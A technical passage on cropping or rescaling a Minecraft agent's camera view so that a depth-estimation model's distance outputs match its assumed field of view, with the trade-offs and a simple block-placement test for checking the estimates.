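Changing the camera to suit the model has the same effect. Lee and colleagues set their virtual camera to 57° to match the NYU photographs. In Minecraft, a developer could lower the field of view from 70° to 50°, or keep the setting and crop each frame. In a frame with 360 rows, keeping the middle 240 rows and the middle two thirds of the columns turns a 70° view into a 50° one and also removes the item bar and hearts.

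Narrowing the view hides more of the ground near the agent. When the agent looks straight ahead over flat ground, the nearest visible point is 2.3 m away at 70° but 3.5 m away at 50°, so it could miss a pit just in front of it. Rescaling the output keeps the whole picture and is safer where the model's assumed focal length is known. Both methods run live with almost no extra computation, but the multiplier or crop has to change whenever sprinting widens the view.

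Although the geometry is exact, it does not guarantee an improvement. *Depth Pro 2* did worse on the film *Spring* when it had the true focal length, and rescaling cannot correct the distortion that wide views caused in some depth maps.

A developer can test the distance estimates by placing blocks at 2, 4 and 8 m and dividing each estimate by the true distance. If the ratio is the same every time, one multiplier will correct all three estimates. If the ratio varies with distance, or between grass and snow, the field of view is not the only problem.
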